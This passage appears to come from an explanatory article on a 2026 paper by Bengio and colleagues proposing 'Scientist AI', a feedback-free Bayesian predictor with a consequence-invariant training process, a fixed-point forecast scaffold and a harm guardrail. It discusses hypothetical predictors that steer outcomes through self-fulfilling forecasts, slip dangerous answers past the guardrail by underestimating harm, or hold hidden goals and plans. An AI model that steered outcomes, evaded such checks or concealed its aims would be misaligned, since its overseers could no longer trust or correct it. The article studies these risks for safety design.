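*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing feedback from the entire training process. Its design, Scientist AI, would train a predictor on a fixed collection of statements to estimate the probability of other statements. It would treat most texts as evidence that somebody made a claim, without assuming the claim is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the evidence.

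Training must be *consequence-invariant*. Informally, this means that the training objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the model must not favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, and also choosing the version with the lowest error after deployment, as the forecasting company did. The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, and training can penalize it for forecasting them wrongly, but not for causing them.

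The formal version requires training to treat two predictors alike if one can be turned into the other by rearranging the future without changing the past or any starting probabilities. In an example from the paper, a number starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. Its chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor could steer the number to any value.

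Swapping up and down throughout the future gives a mirror image that was equally likely at the start. A predictor that the swap does not change must give mirrored forecasts. If it forecasts a 70 percent chance of moving up from 3, it must forecast a 30 percent chance of moving up from −3. It cannot steer the number towards 5 from everywhere, because it would have to push upwards from both 3 and −3. But it could steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they do not analyse.

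Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors. An invariant process that starts symmetrically can still produce a predictor that steers towards 5, as long as it is equally likely to produce one that steers towards −5. They also say that the formal requirement would be hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour, and that exactly how it relates to the informal version is still an open question.

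Developers may add later observations to the dataset and train again, which brings back repeated retraining. The design treats each published forecast as an intervention, which is meant to avoid the confusion that retraining caused at the bank. The predictor must learn to predict what would happen if the system published 10 percent and what would happen if it published 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

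### Choosing which answer to release

The predictor itself does not decide what to publish. Surrounding code, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(event | context, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the condition for a fixed point, as far as the predictor can tell. If several forecasts satisfy it, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If none does, it can look for the forecast that comes closest. In the epidemic, even the closest forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

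A guardrail then compares publishing the forecast with publishing nothing. It withholds the forecast if publishing would raise the log odds of a specified harm by a chosen limit or more. The table applies this to the bank, with a run as the harm and again assuming an 8 percent risk if the newspaper publishes nothing.

| Published forecast | Risk of a run | Log odds of a run | Increase over silence |
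|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | −2.44 | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −2.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 2.85 |
| 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 4.64 |

With a limit of 0.5, the scaffold could publish the forecast of 10 percent but neither of the others. Unlike retraining or the error charge, this procedure favors the fixed point where the bank stays open, but it does so only because someone has defined the harm to avoid. Bengio and colleagues leave the difficult question of which harms to specify to the designers.

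Withholding a forecast is also safe only when people can safely go without it. A hospital that gets no answer may still have to treat the patient. Many small effects can also add up. If ten forecasts each raised the log odds of a run by 0.25, together they would raise the risk from 8 percent to about 51 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the total risk from all released answers stays within an acceptable limit.

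### What the safety bound assumes

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the right places could get dangerous answers past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers would raise the log odds of the specified harm by more than the acceptable total. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

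R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with similar training losses. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but it is harder to show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users might require the predictor to miss the danger in 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

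That number depends heavily on the errors being independent, which the theorem does not assume. A general tendency to underestimate risk could produce all the errors together. An appendix to the paper describes the problem geometrically. Dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards consequences, it could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link with something it does reward. This is plausible but unproven, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the claim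 about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and its guarded answers are safe if the posterior's are. This result does not cover a predictor whose training stops earlier.

The rarity argument also doesn't cover harms that a single answer could cause. For example, one false forecast could start a bank run even if the predictor's errors are not coordinated, so preventing this depends on the accuracy of the predictor and its guardrail.

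Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a capable predictor might develop its own goals even if training never rewarded them. They reply that such a predictor could cause harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, so it would be rare for the same reason as any other dangerous predictor. They also want the system to express its reasoning in statements whose probabilities must be consistent, which should make hidden plans harder to maintain. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may have beliefs it never states.

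Scientist AI is still a design. The paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into attributed claims but gives no complete algorithm for it, and it leaves efficient approximation of the Bayesian posterior to future work. The guarantee applies to a single predictor and doesn't cover interacting predictors, people who misuse honest answers, or agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, but they suggest that retraining one with their method could provide early evidence of whether the method improves safety and accuracy.
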